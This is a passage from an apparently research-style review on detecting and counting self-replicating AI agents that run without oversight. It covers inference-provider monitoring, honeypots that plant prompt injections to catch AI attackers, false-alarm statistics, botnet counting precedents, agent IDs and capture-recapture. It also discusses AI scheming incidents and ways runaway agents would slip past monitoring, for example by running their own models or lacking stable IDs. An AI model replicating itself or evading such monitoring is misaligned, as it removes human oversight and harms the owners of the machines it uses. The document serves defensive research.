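Some of the high ratings are less relevant to self-replicating agents than they seem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 conversations that users had published between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of AI systems scheming or doing something similar, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold over the period. Those incidents came to light because users noticed and posted them, but a population of agents with nobody in charge has no such users. Bollinger and colleagues think the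 only outside record of an agent that runs its own model may be an incident report from somebody who dealt with it and realised that something was wrong.

The three specialists interviewed about behaviour all thought an agent's output was the best clue. Human intruders have limited time and tend to do the minimum, but an agent might do far more than it needs to, or use the skills of a national intelligence service on a trivial target. This could help to tell an AI from a person, but it seems much weaker evidence that nobody is in charge, because an agent could behave the same way after someone gave it a goal and left it unattended.

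The timing of activity may not distinguish AI agents from ordinary software. One documented agent worked on a code repository site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, but plenty of ordinary software also runs day and night.

Agents' habits are more promising in principle, and researchers have already recognised agents on public websites by their names and stock phrases. But the only evidence of odd wording on machines that agents set up is one anecdote about misplaced emojis in system health checks. Bollinger and colleagues concede that this doesn't justify much of an analyst's time. Another interviewee expected a runaway agent to repair the security hole it had used to get in, to keep other attackers out. The paper says this has no direct analogue among human attackers, but the Conficker worm did it in 2008.

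The interviewees also disagreed about how to search. One favoured anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags everything else, because it can in principle catch new threats. An engineer who had worked in security detection said of years of such attempts, "we never really succeeded at that." In the engineer's experience, rules written for known threats worked better, but people can't write such rules for runaway agents until they have caught and studied a few.

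### Where the agent runs

What an observer can see depends on where the agent runs and where its model runs. Bollinger and colleagues describe four types of deployment.

A cloud-hosted enterprise agent runs in the cloud account of the organisation that set it up. The inference provider logs the agent's queries, and the organisation logs its actions. Outsiders see almost nothing unless somebody accidentally makes a dashboard or log file public.

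A SaaS-embedded agent is part of a product that a vendor sells as an online service (SaaS means "software as a service"). The vendor may run the same agent for hundreds of clients at once. Each client sees only a filtered record of its own use, so only the vendor could notice the agent misbehaving in the same way for all of them.

A hybrid agent, such as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, runs on its owner's computer and sends its queries to a model in the cloud. The record of files and commands stays on the computer, while every query goes over the network to an inference provider's known address.

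A fully local agent runs an open-weight model on hardware its operator controls. It has no account with a provider and sends no queries to one. Its externally visible traces are "close to zero."

All of these agents have an operator, but two kinds of self-replicating agent would look like them on the network. A renting agent would look like a hybrid agent, and a weight-carrying agent would look like a fully local one. The mixed kind doesn't fit any of the four deployments, because it sends its queries over the network to other infected machines, whose addresses aren't on any list of inference providers.

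The comparison with fully local agents is also slightly too pessimistic, because a self-replicating agent runs on somebody else's hardware, which the rightful owner can inspect. One interviewee named sudden GPU use as one of the most visible signs of an agent that hosts its own model. A company that rents out GPU servers would probably notice a machine running at full load without a customer, but the owner of a television box probably wouldn't notice an agent running on it.

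### Watching the inference providers

Watching traffic to inference providers could reveal agents that depend on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that such a model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and that some designs need 72 or more. A small number of companies run most of this hardware, so these agents can't avoid them, however they arrived on their current machines. The director called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." That is one person's judgement, in a chapter based on four interviews, but the reasoning holds for agents that need a frontier model.

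A network operator can see that a machine contacted a model provider, when, and how much data it sent, but encryption hides the content. The contact could be revealing if the machine is a door camera or a water pump, which normally has no reason to use a language model. It means very little on an office network, because so many developers now use these services all day. The provider can see the account, the queries and the answers, which are a far better basis for judging what an agent is doing.

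Monitoring this traffic seems to require privileged access, although the paper's summary suggests otherwise. A member of the public can't observe the traffic between a stranger's computer and an inference provider, and elsewhere the paper compares the method to signals intelligence, the interception of communications.

Providers find misuse in their own logs. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. It found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. The figure isn't a count of agents, since one account can run many agents and one person can open several accounts. It also leaves out any accounts that Anthropic missed.

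A provider can observe an operation in detail when the attackers use only its models. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a group, which it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Agents carried out 80% to 90% of the work. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that providers will lose this advantage as attackers combine models from different companies. They cite an attack on the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each company then has only some of the queries, which may look harmless on their own.

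Running agents also leave traces in billing records. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could write 5 million tokens a day, which would cost about $75. A thousand such agents would cost $75,000 a day, and if they were using other people's access keys, some of the keys' owners would presumably notice the charges.

The argument fails if the agent runs its own model. The paper's interviewees didn't think this was a pressing worry. One software engineer called models that run on consumer hardware "really not that smart," and expected the rising price of memory chips to push even more work to the big providers. But an agent doesn't need a frontier model to spread across poorly defended machines. The Toronto worm did so with a small open-weight model, and Palisade's chain of copies from Canada to India used a model that needs a single data-centre GPU. Watching the providers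 is a good way to look for agents that rent their models, and may be the best one available, but it can't rule out agents that run their own.

### Honeypots for AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders set up to attract and study attackers. Because it has no legitimate users, anyone who tries to log in is suspect, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false alarms. This is reasonable for detecting malicious visitors, but a honeypot needs an extra test to tell whether a visitor is an AI.

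*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a honeypot with two such tests. Reworr and Volkov built it at Palisade Research by adapting Cowrie, a well-known program that imitates a server accepting remote logins, and ran it on 10 addresses in various countries. They gave some of the decoys sensitive-sounding domain names and got them listed in search engines that hackers use. This publicity was necessary with only 10 addresses, because a program that tried random IPv4 addresses 10 times a second would take about sixteen months, on average, to reach one of them.

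The first test is a prompt injection, which is text in the decoy that tries to give any language model reading it new instructions to do something odd, such as enter a particular command. Ordinary attack software can't understand these instructions, but a curious person could, so the second test measures how quickly the visitor replies. Palisade's own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read the message and type an answer. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so a quick reply can rule out a person but isn't enough to identify an AI. A visitor that passes the first test counts as a potential AI agent, and one that passes both counts as confirmed.

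In about three months, the honeypot logged 8,130,731 interactions and 8 potential agents, or roughly one per million. One of the 8 often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person playing along. The speed test can also miss real agents. An agent running on Anthropic's television boxes, at 0.39 tokens a second, would not have finished a word in 1.7 seconds, so it could never count as confirmed.

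By December 2025, the public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 potential agents are separate attempts, and the dashboard lists only seven addresses for them. Six of the attempts came from two neighbouring addresses. If one attacker used both, there may have been only six attackers. The interaction count also overstates the number of attackers, since the busiest address made more than 156,000 attempts.

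Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the latest published figures, which cover over 21 million interactions as of early 2026. The count was still 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed, after more than four million further interactions. Perhaps few attackers were using autonomous agents on servers that looked unimportant, and the better ones had more valuable targets. The test may also have been becoming less effective, because it works only on models that follow instructions from strangers, and developers now train their models not to. In that case, the number of agents could have grown even though the count stayed flat.

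Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tested honeypots that don't depend on this kind of obedience. Visitors have to write something to get what they want from the decoy, and a classifier compares the style with samples from known models. Combined with whatever name the agent gave for its model, this identified the right one of 15 models 90% to 92% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. Separate tests identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. The writing still helped when the researchers told agents to give a false name, although the names themselves became useless.

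These were laboratory tests, and the style classifier always picks the closest match among the models it covers, so it may misidentify any other model. Even a correct answer identifies only the model. If agents running the same open-weight model break into two companies, they could be copies from one population or separate agents used by two unrelated people who downloaded that model. Such a honeypot could still help investigators rule out a connection if the two intruders run different models, provided agents in the population don't switch models.

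To look for runaway agents in particular, Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest decoys that offer what such an agent would need, such as GPU clusters, cloud credentials or cryptocurrency. Many other visitors want these things too. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. In 84 days, it recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most came from automated programs that were looking for exposed servers and checking which models they had. Some visitors tried to install software to mine cryptocurrency. The first few requests from an agent looking for a GPU might look much the same as this other traffic.

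Coverage may be the easiest of these problems to fix. Amazon's MadPot system has tens of thousands of decoy sensors, compared with Palisade's 10 addresses. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on AI agents, which would cost much less than building new networks.

### False alarms

Most AI agents online are doing what somebody asked them to. AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025, according to figures from the security firm Human Security in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), and more than 95% of it involved shopping, media or travel. Agents were still a tiny part of the total, but their traffic was growing much faster than traffic from programs that collect web pages to train AI.

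When self-replicating agents are rare, even a good test for them produces mostly false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000,000 agents on the internet and 100 of them are self-replicating. A test that catches 90% of the self-replicating agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 of the other agents.

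Anyone who reported the number of alarms as the number of self-replicating agents would be out by a factor of 100. There is a standard correction, which epidemiologists use for disease tests. If N is the number of agents tested, A the number of alarms, d the share of self-replicating agents that the test catches and f the share of ordinary agents that it wrongly flags, the true number is

(A − fN) / (d − f)

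With the figures above, the corrected estimate is (10,089 − 10,000) / 0.89 = 100. But the correction is useless unless f is known very precisely, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point in f shifts the estimate by more than ten times the true number. If the test really flags 1.1% of ordinary agents and the investigators believe it flags 1%, they will get 11,089 alarms and estimate that there are about 1,220 self-replicating agents. If the real rate is 0.9%, their estimate will be about minus 1,020.

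Palisade's honeypot has the same problem on a smaller scale. One false detection per 1.5 million interactions would account for all 14 of its potential agents.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates, applying it to the 10,089 flagged agents would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. In practice, the mistakes are likely to be related, because a legitimate programming agent that works all night, sends thousands of queries and rents new servers could set off several of the tests in this section at once.

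Removing known agents from the pool before testing would also help. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry an ID, a credential that other systems can verify cryptographically. If such IDs cleared 99% of the ordinary agents in the example and none of the self-replicating ones, the original test would give 90 true alarms and only 100 false ones. Microsoft, Cloudflare and Okta already offer forms of agent identification, but these systems don't yet work fully with one another.

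Security teams have to investigate the remaining alarms, and they are already behind. According to a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, they receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never look at 67% of them. A team that investigated a random third of the alarms in the example would look at about 30 of the 90 real ones.

Some apparent AI agents turn out to be people. Bollinger and colleagues mention a social network for AI agents where, according to later analysis, people ran or directed a significant share of the accounts. For security, the more important mistake is to assume that a real agent is acting on its own, because an attack by an AI agent usually has a person behind it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues discuss two such attacks in connection with inference providers. In one, a group of people used agents to do most of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations.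 Hackers were behind the other, which targeted the Mexican government. An investigator who finds an AI agent inside a company's network should assume that somebody sent it, unless there is good evidence otherwise.

It is hard to say what evidence would show that an agent is outside human control. An agent that pauses at important decisions may be waiting for a person's approval, but one that never pauses may still have an owner who trusts it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues call the problem of telling whether a highly autonomous agent is under human control "unsolved." Better records would at least let researchers measure how often their tests are wrong. One specialist who spoke to Bollinger and colleagues said that security teams don't currently record whether an attack involved AI, because they don't need to know that to stop it.

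## Changing identifiers and double counting

Even a test that never mistook an ordinary visitor for a self-replicating agent would only produce a list of identifiers, such as addresses, accounts or names, which researchers would still have to convert into a number of machines. The Torpig botnet had almost seven times as many addresses as machines. For the Storm botnet, counting the bots' own ID numbers gave a total more than twenty times too high.

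### Two errors in opposite directions

Suppose 1,000 infected machines each get a new address every midnight. An observer who logs every address from Monday to Sunday will collect up to 7,000. The total will be lower if the internet provider gives the same address to two infected machines on different days, because that address appears in the log only once. If the addresses change at random times of day instead, the log can reach 8,000, because each machine starts and ends the week partway through an address and so uses eight on average.

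Now suppose the 1,000 machines share addresses in groups of ten, as computers in small offices do. If the addresses never change, the observer will log 100 of them, however long the observation lasts. If each group's address changes every midnight, the log will contain 700 addresses after a week and 1,000 after ten days. The ten-day total matches the number of machines only by coincidence, and it will rise to 1,100 the next day.

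### Code Red after the first day

On 1 August 2001, when Code Red began its second outbreak, someone on a mailing list for network operators asked whether CAIDA's graph of infected hosts counted addresses and whether it allowed for duplicates. Bellovin (2001) replied in *Re: Code Red growth stats* that CAIDA didn't say, but that the graph probably showed distinct addresses.

The difference hardly mattered on the first day, but it soon became very large. CAIDA's *Dynamic IP Addresses*, a slide from that August, gives a maximum of about 180,000 addresses in any two hours and more than 4 million in about a week. The log that Moore and colleagues later published had only 2 million over two weeks. One week shouldn't have a larger total than two, so the slide probably included addresses that the researchers later excluded.

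To check whether there had been 2 million infected machines, Moore and colleagues counted two things for each small block of neighbouring addresses: how many addresses sent the worm's probes at any time during the two weeks, and the largest number that did so within any two hours. If infected machines keep their addresses, the two counts should be about equal. If they keep swapping addresses within the block, only the first count rises. For example, a block might have 150 infected addresses in total but only 10 in its busiest two hours.

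In some blocks the total number of addresses equalled the two-hour maximum, but in many more it was well above it, up to fifteen times as high. Moore and colleagues called this the DHCP effect, after the system that assigns temporary addresses. They concluded that counting addresses does not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods longer than 24 hours. Their figure of 359,104 for the July outbreak is fairly safe by this standard because it covers less than a day.

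The test can't prove that the same machines were coming back. A block would look the same if owners cleaned ten infected machines in it every day and the worm infected ten others. But this is unlikely to have happened up to fifteen times in two weeks, given how slowly most owners patched their machines.

Moore and colleagues had less success with shared addresses. An address with ten infected machines behind it should send about ten times as many probes as an address with one. But the machines and their connections varied so much in speed that they could detect only the most obvious cases.

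In the notes to *The Dataset on the Code-Red Worms*, CAIDA warns anyone reusing the data that each entry is only a newly active address, which may belong to a computer already in the data. The worm's probes contained nothing that could show whether it did.

### Torpig's ID numbers

Torpig infected Windows PCs and stole bank logins, card numbers and passwords. Its bots found their command server through a changing list of domain names, as Conficker's did. Torpig's operators failed to register all the names in advance, so Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, were able to register some and receive the bots' reports for ten days (*Your Botnet is My Botnet*, 2009). The operators then sent out a version of Torpig that generated different names, and the team lost control.

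Each infected machine contacted the server every 20 minutes and included an ID number in its report. Torpig computed the ID from the model and serial number of the machine's hard disk, using a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same number. If it couldn't read those details, it used a serial number that Windows gives to each disk volume.

The ID therefore stayed the same when the machine restarted or changed its address. A new hard disk would have changed it, but replacing the disk would also have removed Torpig. The researchers knew this from reverse-engineering Torpig's code, so they didn't have to guess from the traffic whether the ID was stable.

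The researchers still had to check that no two machines had the same ID. Each report also listed the version of Windows, the country settings, and the build and version of Torpig. These four values should have been the same in all reports with the same ID, but in 2,079 cases they weren't. So the researchers counted each different combination of the ID and these four values as one machine, which raised the total from 180,835 to 182,914.

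Some of these machines belonged to people studying Torpig. Researchers often run malware on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and standard virtual machines have disks with known default serial numbers. The team removed 40 hosts with IDs derived from those numbers, along with 74 hosts that had sent requests no real Torpig bot would make. The final count was 182,800 machines.

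This method could still count a machine twice if its owner changed the country settings during the ten days, or miss one if two similar PCs had the same ID. But all the corrections together changed the total by only about 1%. In the same ten days, the server received connections from 1,247,642 addresses. The size of the error depended heavily on the country:

| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
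| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.7 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.8 |

Germany had fewer than half as many infections as the United States, but counting addresses made it appear to have twice as many. One machine used 694 addresses in the ten days, and 706 machines used more than a hundred each.

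The reports also included each machine's address on its own local network, which let the researchers detect address sharing. About 79% of the machines were behind a NAT router or something similar. Most of these may have been the only infected machine at their public address, but the researchers found 9,336 machines that shared 2,753 public addresses. Counting addresses would have understated this group by a factor of more than three. The group made up about 5% of the botnet, so address sharing affected the total much less than changing addresses did.

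The number of IDs seen in an hour was on average only 1.3% below the number of addresses, because a machine that reports every 20 minutes rarely changes its address between reports. Over a day, the difference was 36.5%, so even the 24-hour limit suggested for Code Red was too long for Torpig. New addresses kept appearing at an average of 4,690 an hour for as long as the researchers watched, whereas more than three-quarters of the machines had appeared within the first 48 hours.

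An hourly count works well only if bots report often. If each bot reported once a day at a random time, an hourly count would miss most of them.

Stone-Gross and colleagues point out that the average number of addresses per day, 179,866, was also close to the total number of machines over the ten days. This looks like a coincidence, because only the total grows with the length of the observation. The match would probably have been worse after five days or twenty.

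### When the machines have no stable ID

Few botnets have an ID as good as Torpig's. In Hajime, a botnet of small connected devices, each bot makes a new ID whenever it restarts. Some of these IDs don't last as long as the device's IP address.

Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, measured how much counting IP addresses overstates the number of devices. They used RIPE Atlas, a project in which volunteers connect small measuring devices to their home networks. Each device has a permanent ID, so the true number is known. Counting by address gave 1.14 times the true number over one day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days.

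Their correction, called CARDCount, starts from how long addresses last. If each machine keeps an address for a time d and the observer watches for a time T, each machine uses (d + T)/d addresses on average. Someone who has logged A addresses can therefore estimate the number of machines as

A × d / (d + T)

If 8,000 addresses are observed over a week and addresses change daily, the estimate is 8,000 × 1/8 = 1,000. How long customers keep an address varies between internet providers, and may also vary among customers of the same provider. CARDCount therefore makes a separate estimate for each provider's network, averaging d/(d + T) over the address durations that the RIPE Atlas devices recorded there.

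The formula also helps explain the Torpig figures. A machine that changes its address once a day should use about 11 addresses in ten days. The German average was 13.3, so some machines must have changed theirs more than once a day.

CARDCount's estimate for the RIPE Atlas devices was 98% of the true number over a day and 91% over 28 days. A rival method, which uses the largest number of addresses active at the same time in each network, did better over 28 days, at 97%, because the devices are almost always switched on. Böck and colleagues then simulated an observer with only a 30% chance of noticing each device in any given hour. Over a month, the rival method's estimate was only 48% of the true number, while CARDCount's was 89%.

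Böck and colleagues applied the methods to 28 days of data from a sample of the Hajime botnet in early 2018 and got very different answers. Counting addresses gave 33,496 bots, CARDCount gave 7,269, and the largest number active at once was 3,521. They report that CARDCount was 51.6% more accurate than this peak count, but that figure treats CARDCount's own estimate as the true number, which nobody knows. The sample also covers only about 1.5% of Hajime's addresses, because the researchers lacked enough data on how long addresses last in the other networks.

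CARDCount can undercount machines that are infected only briefly. If seven machines were infected for one day each, one after another, it could count them as a single machine with seven addresses. It also can't correct for shared addresses, and 9.5% of the Hajime addresses had at least two bots behind them at the same time. Böck and colleagues say there is no general way to count such bots unless they have IDs.

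Changing identifiers also distort capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two lists. A machine that changes its address between the lists looks like two machines.

### Footprint and live population

Even with a perfect ID, there is more than one correct way to measure a botnet's size. Torpig infected 182,800 machines at some point during the ten days (its footprint), but only about 49,000 contacted the server in a typical hour (its live population).

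Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007), in *My Botnet Is Bigger Than Yours*, drew this distinction because people who quoted the size of a botnet seldom meant the same thing. The footprint shows how widely an infection has spread. The live population, which they define as the bots connected to the command channel at the same time, shows how many machines would carry out an order given now. Some machines in a footprint are switched off, and others have been cleaned. About a quarter of the machines in Torpig's footprint were first infected during the ten days.

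Rajab and colleagues measured the footprints and live populations of botnets controlled through IRC, an old chat system. Each bot joined a chat channel under its own ID, and 52% of the botnets revealed who was in the channel. Counting IDs gave footprints of more than 450,000 for the largest botnets, while counting addresses gave around 100,000. The live populations were usually a few thousand. Bots came and went quickly, and a chat server could handle only a limited number at once.

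For all the botnets together, Rajab and colleagues counted 1,153,371 IDs and 426,279 addresses. Neither total allows for machines that belonged to several botnets.

Botnet operators sometimes moved their bots to another botnet for a while, so the same machines could appear in both footprints. They also had bots open extra connections to a chat server, called clones, each of which looked like another bot. Rajab and colleagues found clones in 20 botnets with a combined footprint of about 130,000 bots. Those bots made 2,383,500 clones, about 18 each, excluding those made to overwhelm a server.

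The closest botnet precedent for a host that runs many instances of an AI agent is cloning, in which one bot opened extra connections. Each clone was still the same bot, so counting clones as bots was a mistake. A second instance of an agent can work on its own task if the model can run both fast enough, so counting instances is reasonable as long as nobody reports them as machines.

Rajab and colleagues recommended stating what a size estimate refers to and combining several independent views of the same botnet. The second recommendation is harder to follow because most observers have only one view.

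### Storm and the people studying it

Storm was a botnet that sent spam. Its bots had no central server and found one another through Overnet, a peer-to-peer network originally used for file sharing. Each participant had a 128-bit ID. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues (2008) built a crawler to count the bots, described in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*. A crawler asks each participant for the addresses of others, then asks those participants the same question, until it finds no new ones.

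On a typical day, counting IDs would have given more than 900,000 bots, and counting addresses more than 300,000. Kanich and colleagues think the real number was below 40,000.

The researchers could tell that most of the IDs were false because a bug in Storm's random-number generator limited it to 32,767 different IDs. More than 860,000 of the IDs in a typical day's count therefore can't have come from Storm. The bug also makes a count of the genuine IDs lower than the number of bots. At one moment in February 2008, the crawler classed 38,630 participants as active bots, which is more than the number of possible IDs, so some of them must have shared an ID.

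Many of the impostors were researchers or people trying to sabotage the botnet. In April 2008, Kanich and colleagues listed seven other parties on the network. One in Germany was flooding it with thousands of fake addresses, and another on the American east coast had 257 IDs at a single address. About 5,000 hosts with forged addresses had suddenly appeared on the afternoon of 10 March. The team's own crawler used a new random ID for every message, so anyone counting IDs over time would have mistaken it for millions of bots.

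The count also included ordinary file sharers, because Storm's bots used the same network as them until October 2007. In one 24-hour sample from that network, 35% of the participants had IDs that Storm could have produced. Kanich and colleagues had earlier tried to separate the two groups by behaviour. Excluding participants who published descriptions of files, as file sharers do, left 94% of the sample, while accepting only those who searched for entries known to belong to Storm left one bot.

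The crawler eventually contacted each participant about every 30 seconds and counted it as active only if it gave enough correct replies to several kinds of message. The forged hosts of 10 March never replied, so they soon dropped out of the count. The resulting counts were close to those for participants with genuine Storm IDs, which is good evidence that the method worked.

But a strict test can also exclude real bots. Many were behind NAT routers that blocked unsolicited messages, so they couldn't reply to the crawler. In January 2008, the team changed the crawler so that more of these bots would contact it first. The active count was 22,833 the day before the change and 37,472 the day after. Unless the botnet grew between the two counts, the original crawler had missed more than a third of the bots that the changed one counted.

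Kanich and colleagues argue that it is "fundamentally suspect" to assume that an ID or address is permanent or unique, and that researchers should check this independently before relying on it. They admit that they have no reliable way to exclude other researchers from their count, because a skilled researcher can write software that behaves exactly like a bot. People who study AI agents also run test agents, which a count of agents could include by mistake.

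### What identifies an AI agent

An AI agent has more identifiers than a bot, but none in the table is as useful as Torpig's ID. An access key is a secret code that a program sends to an online service to identify the customer.

| Identifier | How one instance can have several | How several instances can share one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IP address | The network assigns a new one | They run on one host or behind one NAT router |
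| Account with an inference provider | Someone opens more than one | They all send queries through it |
| Access key | Someone replaces the old key | Each copy receives the same key |
| Chosen name | The agent picks another | The copies keep the original's name |
| Model | A renting agent switches to another provider | Anyone can run the same open-weight model |

The errors in every row can be overcounts or undercounts, and the same population can produce both at once. If 12 instances send their queries through one account and use 40 names, the provider counts 1 agent and the websites they visit count 40.

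Accounts and keys are the most useful of these identifiers to an inference provider because they can be traced to a customer. But *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which proposes a way to identify agents, points out that user accounts only distinguish between different users' systems, not between instances working for the same user.

Names are easier for outsiders to collect, but agents can give false ones. Writing style, which Pasquini and colleagues tested, can at best identify the model an agent runs on, not the individual agent.

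Torpig's developers built an ID into the malware, and its bots sent it to their command server with every report. A population of agents with nobody in charge has no operator who needs to keep track of the copies. The copies might still need to tell one another apart, for example to avoid attacking a machine they already occupy, but they could do that with temporary labels that mean nothing to an outsider.

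### Copies, restarts and mergers

Researchers studying Torpig could count hard disks, which are physical objects. An agent is software, so it is harder to tell when two observations concern the same agent.

Copying is the easiest case to count. When an agent sets up a copy that runs alongside the original, there are two instances, even if they have the same model, instructions and notes. They may soon diverge, because each adds its own experiences to its notes. Identical old notes on two machines are good evidence that the agents have a common origin, but they don't show that the agents are still in contact.

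Restarting is worse for anyone who keeps a running total. If an instance is one running copy, then restarting it from the same notes produces a new instance. Suppose 12 instances each restart once an hour for a week. No more than 12 ever run at a time, but a log that gives each start a new number will have 2,016 entries. That total correctly counts starts but greatly overstates the population. Storm and Hajime caused the same problem on a smaller scale, because their bots chose new IDs when they restarted.

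The choice of unit can add to double counting. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of research, mentions proposals for identifiers that would distinguish between different conversations with the same model. These would help trace a harm to the conversation that led to it. But an agent working on a long task might start many conversations with its model, so a count of conversations would include the same agent many times.

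Merging can make a population appear to shrink. Two instances could combine their notes, after which one stops and the other continues with everything both had learned. The number of instances falls by one, although the agents may have lost only some speed. Defenders who had just closed an account might wrongly conclude that closing it caused the drop.

Investigators can count agents without settling what "the same agent" means. If they count the instances running at one moment, it doesn't matter whether an agent that restarts is still the same one. Over longer periods, if owners let them inspect the machines, they can count host computers, which stay the same however often the agents on them restart. Assigning blame is harder. If an instance steals money and then restarts or merges with another, the original instance no longer exists, so investigators need a record connecting it to what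 is running now.

### Proposed IDs for agents

Several researchers have proposed giving agents IDs that would provide such a record. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes IDs for particular instances, which could come with information about the system, such as who deployed it and whether it met safety standards. If a client complained about an instance, or someone hijacked it, investigators could use its ID to tell it apart from other instances of the same system.

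*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to process IDs, the numbers an operating system gives to running programs. Process IDs let a computer's owner stop one program without stopping the rest, and agent IDs could similarly let someone act against only the agent causing harm. Access keys and login tokens already partly serve this purpose when agents use online services. But attackers could also use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

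A website that deals only with agents could refuse any visitor without an ID. Most websites also serve people and ordinary software, so a visitor without an ID might be a person, an ordinary program or an agent. Requiring IDs for all software would solve this in theory, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls it potentially infeasible, because ordinary programs don't have them.

The proposals are also at an early stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it is too soon to say whether they will work at scale, and the obstacles include cost, compatibility with existing systems, and attempts to tamper with IDs or get around them.

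IDs are hard to use for counting self-replicating agents because they depend on cooperation. A company that wants websites to accept its agents has a reason to register them, but an agent that runs on other people's computers without permission has no reason to register itself. A register of IDs could give a good count of the agents that nobody is worried about. But subtracting that count from an estimate of all agents won't reveal how many are self-replicating, because even a small percentage error in the estimate could be far larger than the number of self-replicating agents.

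An agent might also have a valid ID when it gets out of control. If it copied its credentials along with its other files, every copy could present the same ID, and the register would show one agent however many were running. If the issuer cancelled the ID, websites that require one would block all the copies, but the copies would keep running on their hosts.

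## Estimating the part of a population nobody has seen

A list of infected hosts is incomplete even after researchers have removed every duplicate. To estimate how many hosts are missing, they can compare it with a second, independently made list. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Its simplest form, the Lincoln-Petersen method, is named after Lincoln, who studied American waterfowl, and Petersen, who studied young plaice in a Danish fjord.

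### The overlap between two lists

Suppose one observer has a list of 4,000 infected hosts, another has a list of 5,000, and 1,000 hosts are on both. The first observer caught 1,000 of the second observer's 5,000 hosts, or one in five. If the first observer also caught one in five of all the infected hosts, the total must be 20,000. In general, the estimate is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of hosts on both. The two lists together contain 8,000 different hosts, so the estimate implies that another 12,000 escaped both observers.

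Chance has little effect on numbers this large, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 21,000. But if the lists had 40 and 50 hosts, with 10 on both, the estimate would be 200 and the interval would run from about 110 to 270. A young population of self-replicating agents might well be that small. If no host were on both lists, the formula would give no estimate.

The formula depends on four assumptions, which Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2017) list in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation*. Observers must be able to recognise the same host on both lists, the population must not change, every host must be equally likely to get onto a list, and being on one list must not affect a host's chance of being on the other.

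### When the assumptions fail

Changing identifiers break the first assumption. If 500 of the 1,000 hosts seen by both observers change addresses between the two sightings, they no longer count as matches. The lists stay the same length, but the overlap falls to 500, so the estimate doubles to 40,000. Shared addresses make the estimate too low, because two different hosts behind the same NAT router look like a match when each observer sees one of them.

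Two lists of AI agents may have no identifier in common. An inference provider records accounts and a website records the names visitors choose, so nobody can tell how many agents are on both lists. Two inference providers both record accounts, but an agent that rents from only one of them can never appear in the other's log. The overlap would be tiny, so the formula would give an enormous population.

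Arrivals and departures also reduce the overlap. Suppose there are always 20,000 infected hosts, but between the two counts owners clean half of them and the worm infects 10,000 others. Only 2,000 of the first observer's 4,000 hosts are still infected. The second observer, who detects a quarter of all infected hosts, finds 500 of them, so the estimate is again 40,000. This exceeds both the live population of 20,000 and the footprint of 30,000. Making both lists over the same period avoids most of this problem.

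Unequal chances of being seen usually push the estimate down. Suppose 10,000 of the 20,000 hosts are easy to see and the other 10,000 are hard. The first observer catches 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the second catches 40% and 10%. Their lists still have 4,000 and 5,000 hosts, but now 1,300 are on both, so the estimate is about 15,400. If neither observer could see any of the hard hosts, the estimate would be 10,000. That would be a good count of the visible hosts, but nothing in the data would show that the others existed.

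One list can also influence the other. If the second observer copies some entries from the first, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If the first observer warns owners, who then clean their machines, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

Several of these problems can affect the same pair of lists. On 25 January 2009, the telescope counted 1.27 million Conficker addresses and the sinkhole counted 1.51 million, with 580,722 on both lists. The formula gives a total of 3.3 million. False detections and proxies make this too high, and machines that neither instrument could detect make it too low. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so 3.3 million isn't much better than the two raw counts.

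### Counting the internet's used addresses

Capture-recapture is more reliable when the identifier is itself the thing being counted. *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture* (Zander, Andrew and colleagues, 2013) estimates how many IPv4 addresses were in use. Matching was easy because it didn't matter whether one computer or twenty had used an address.

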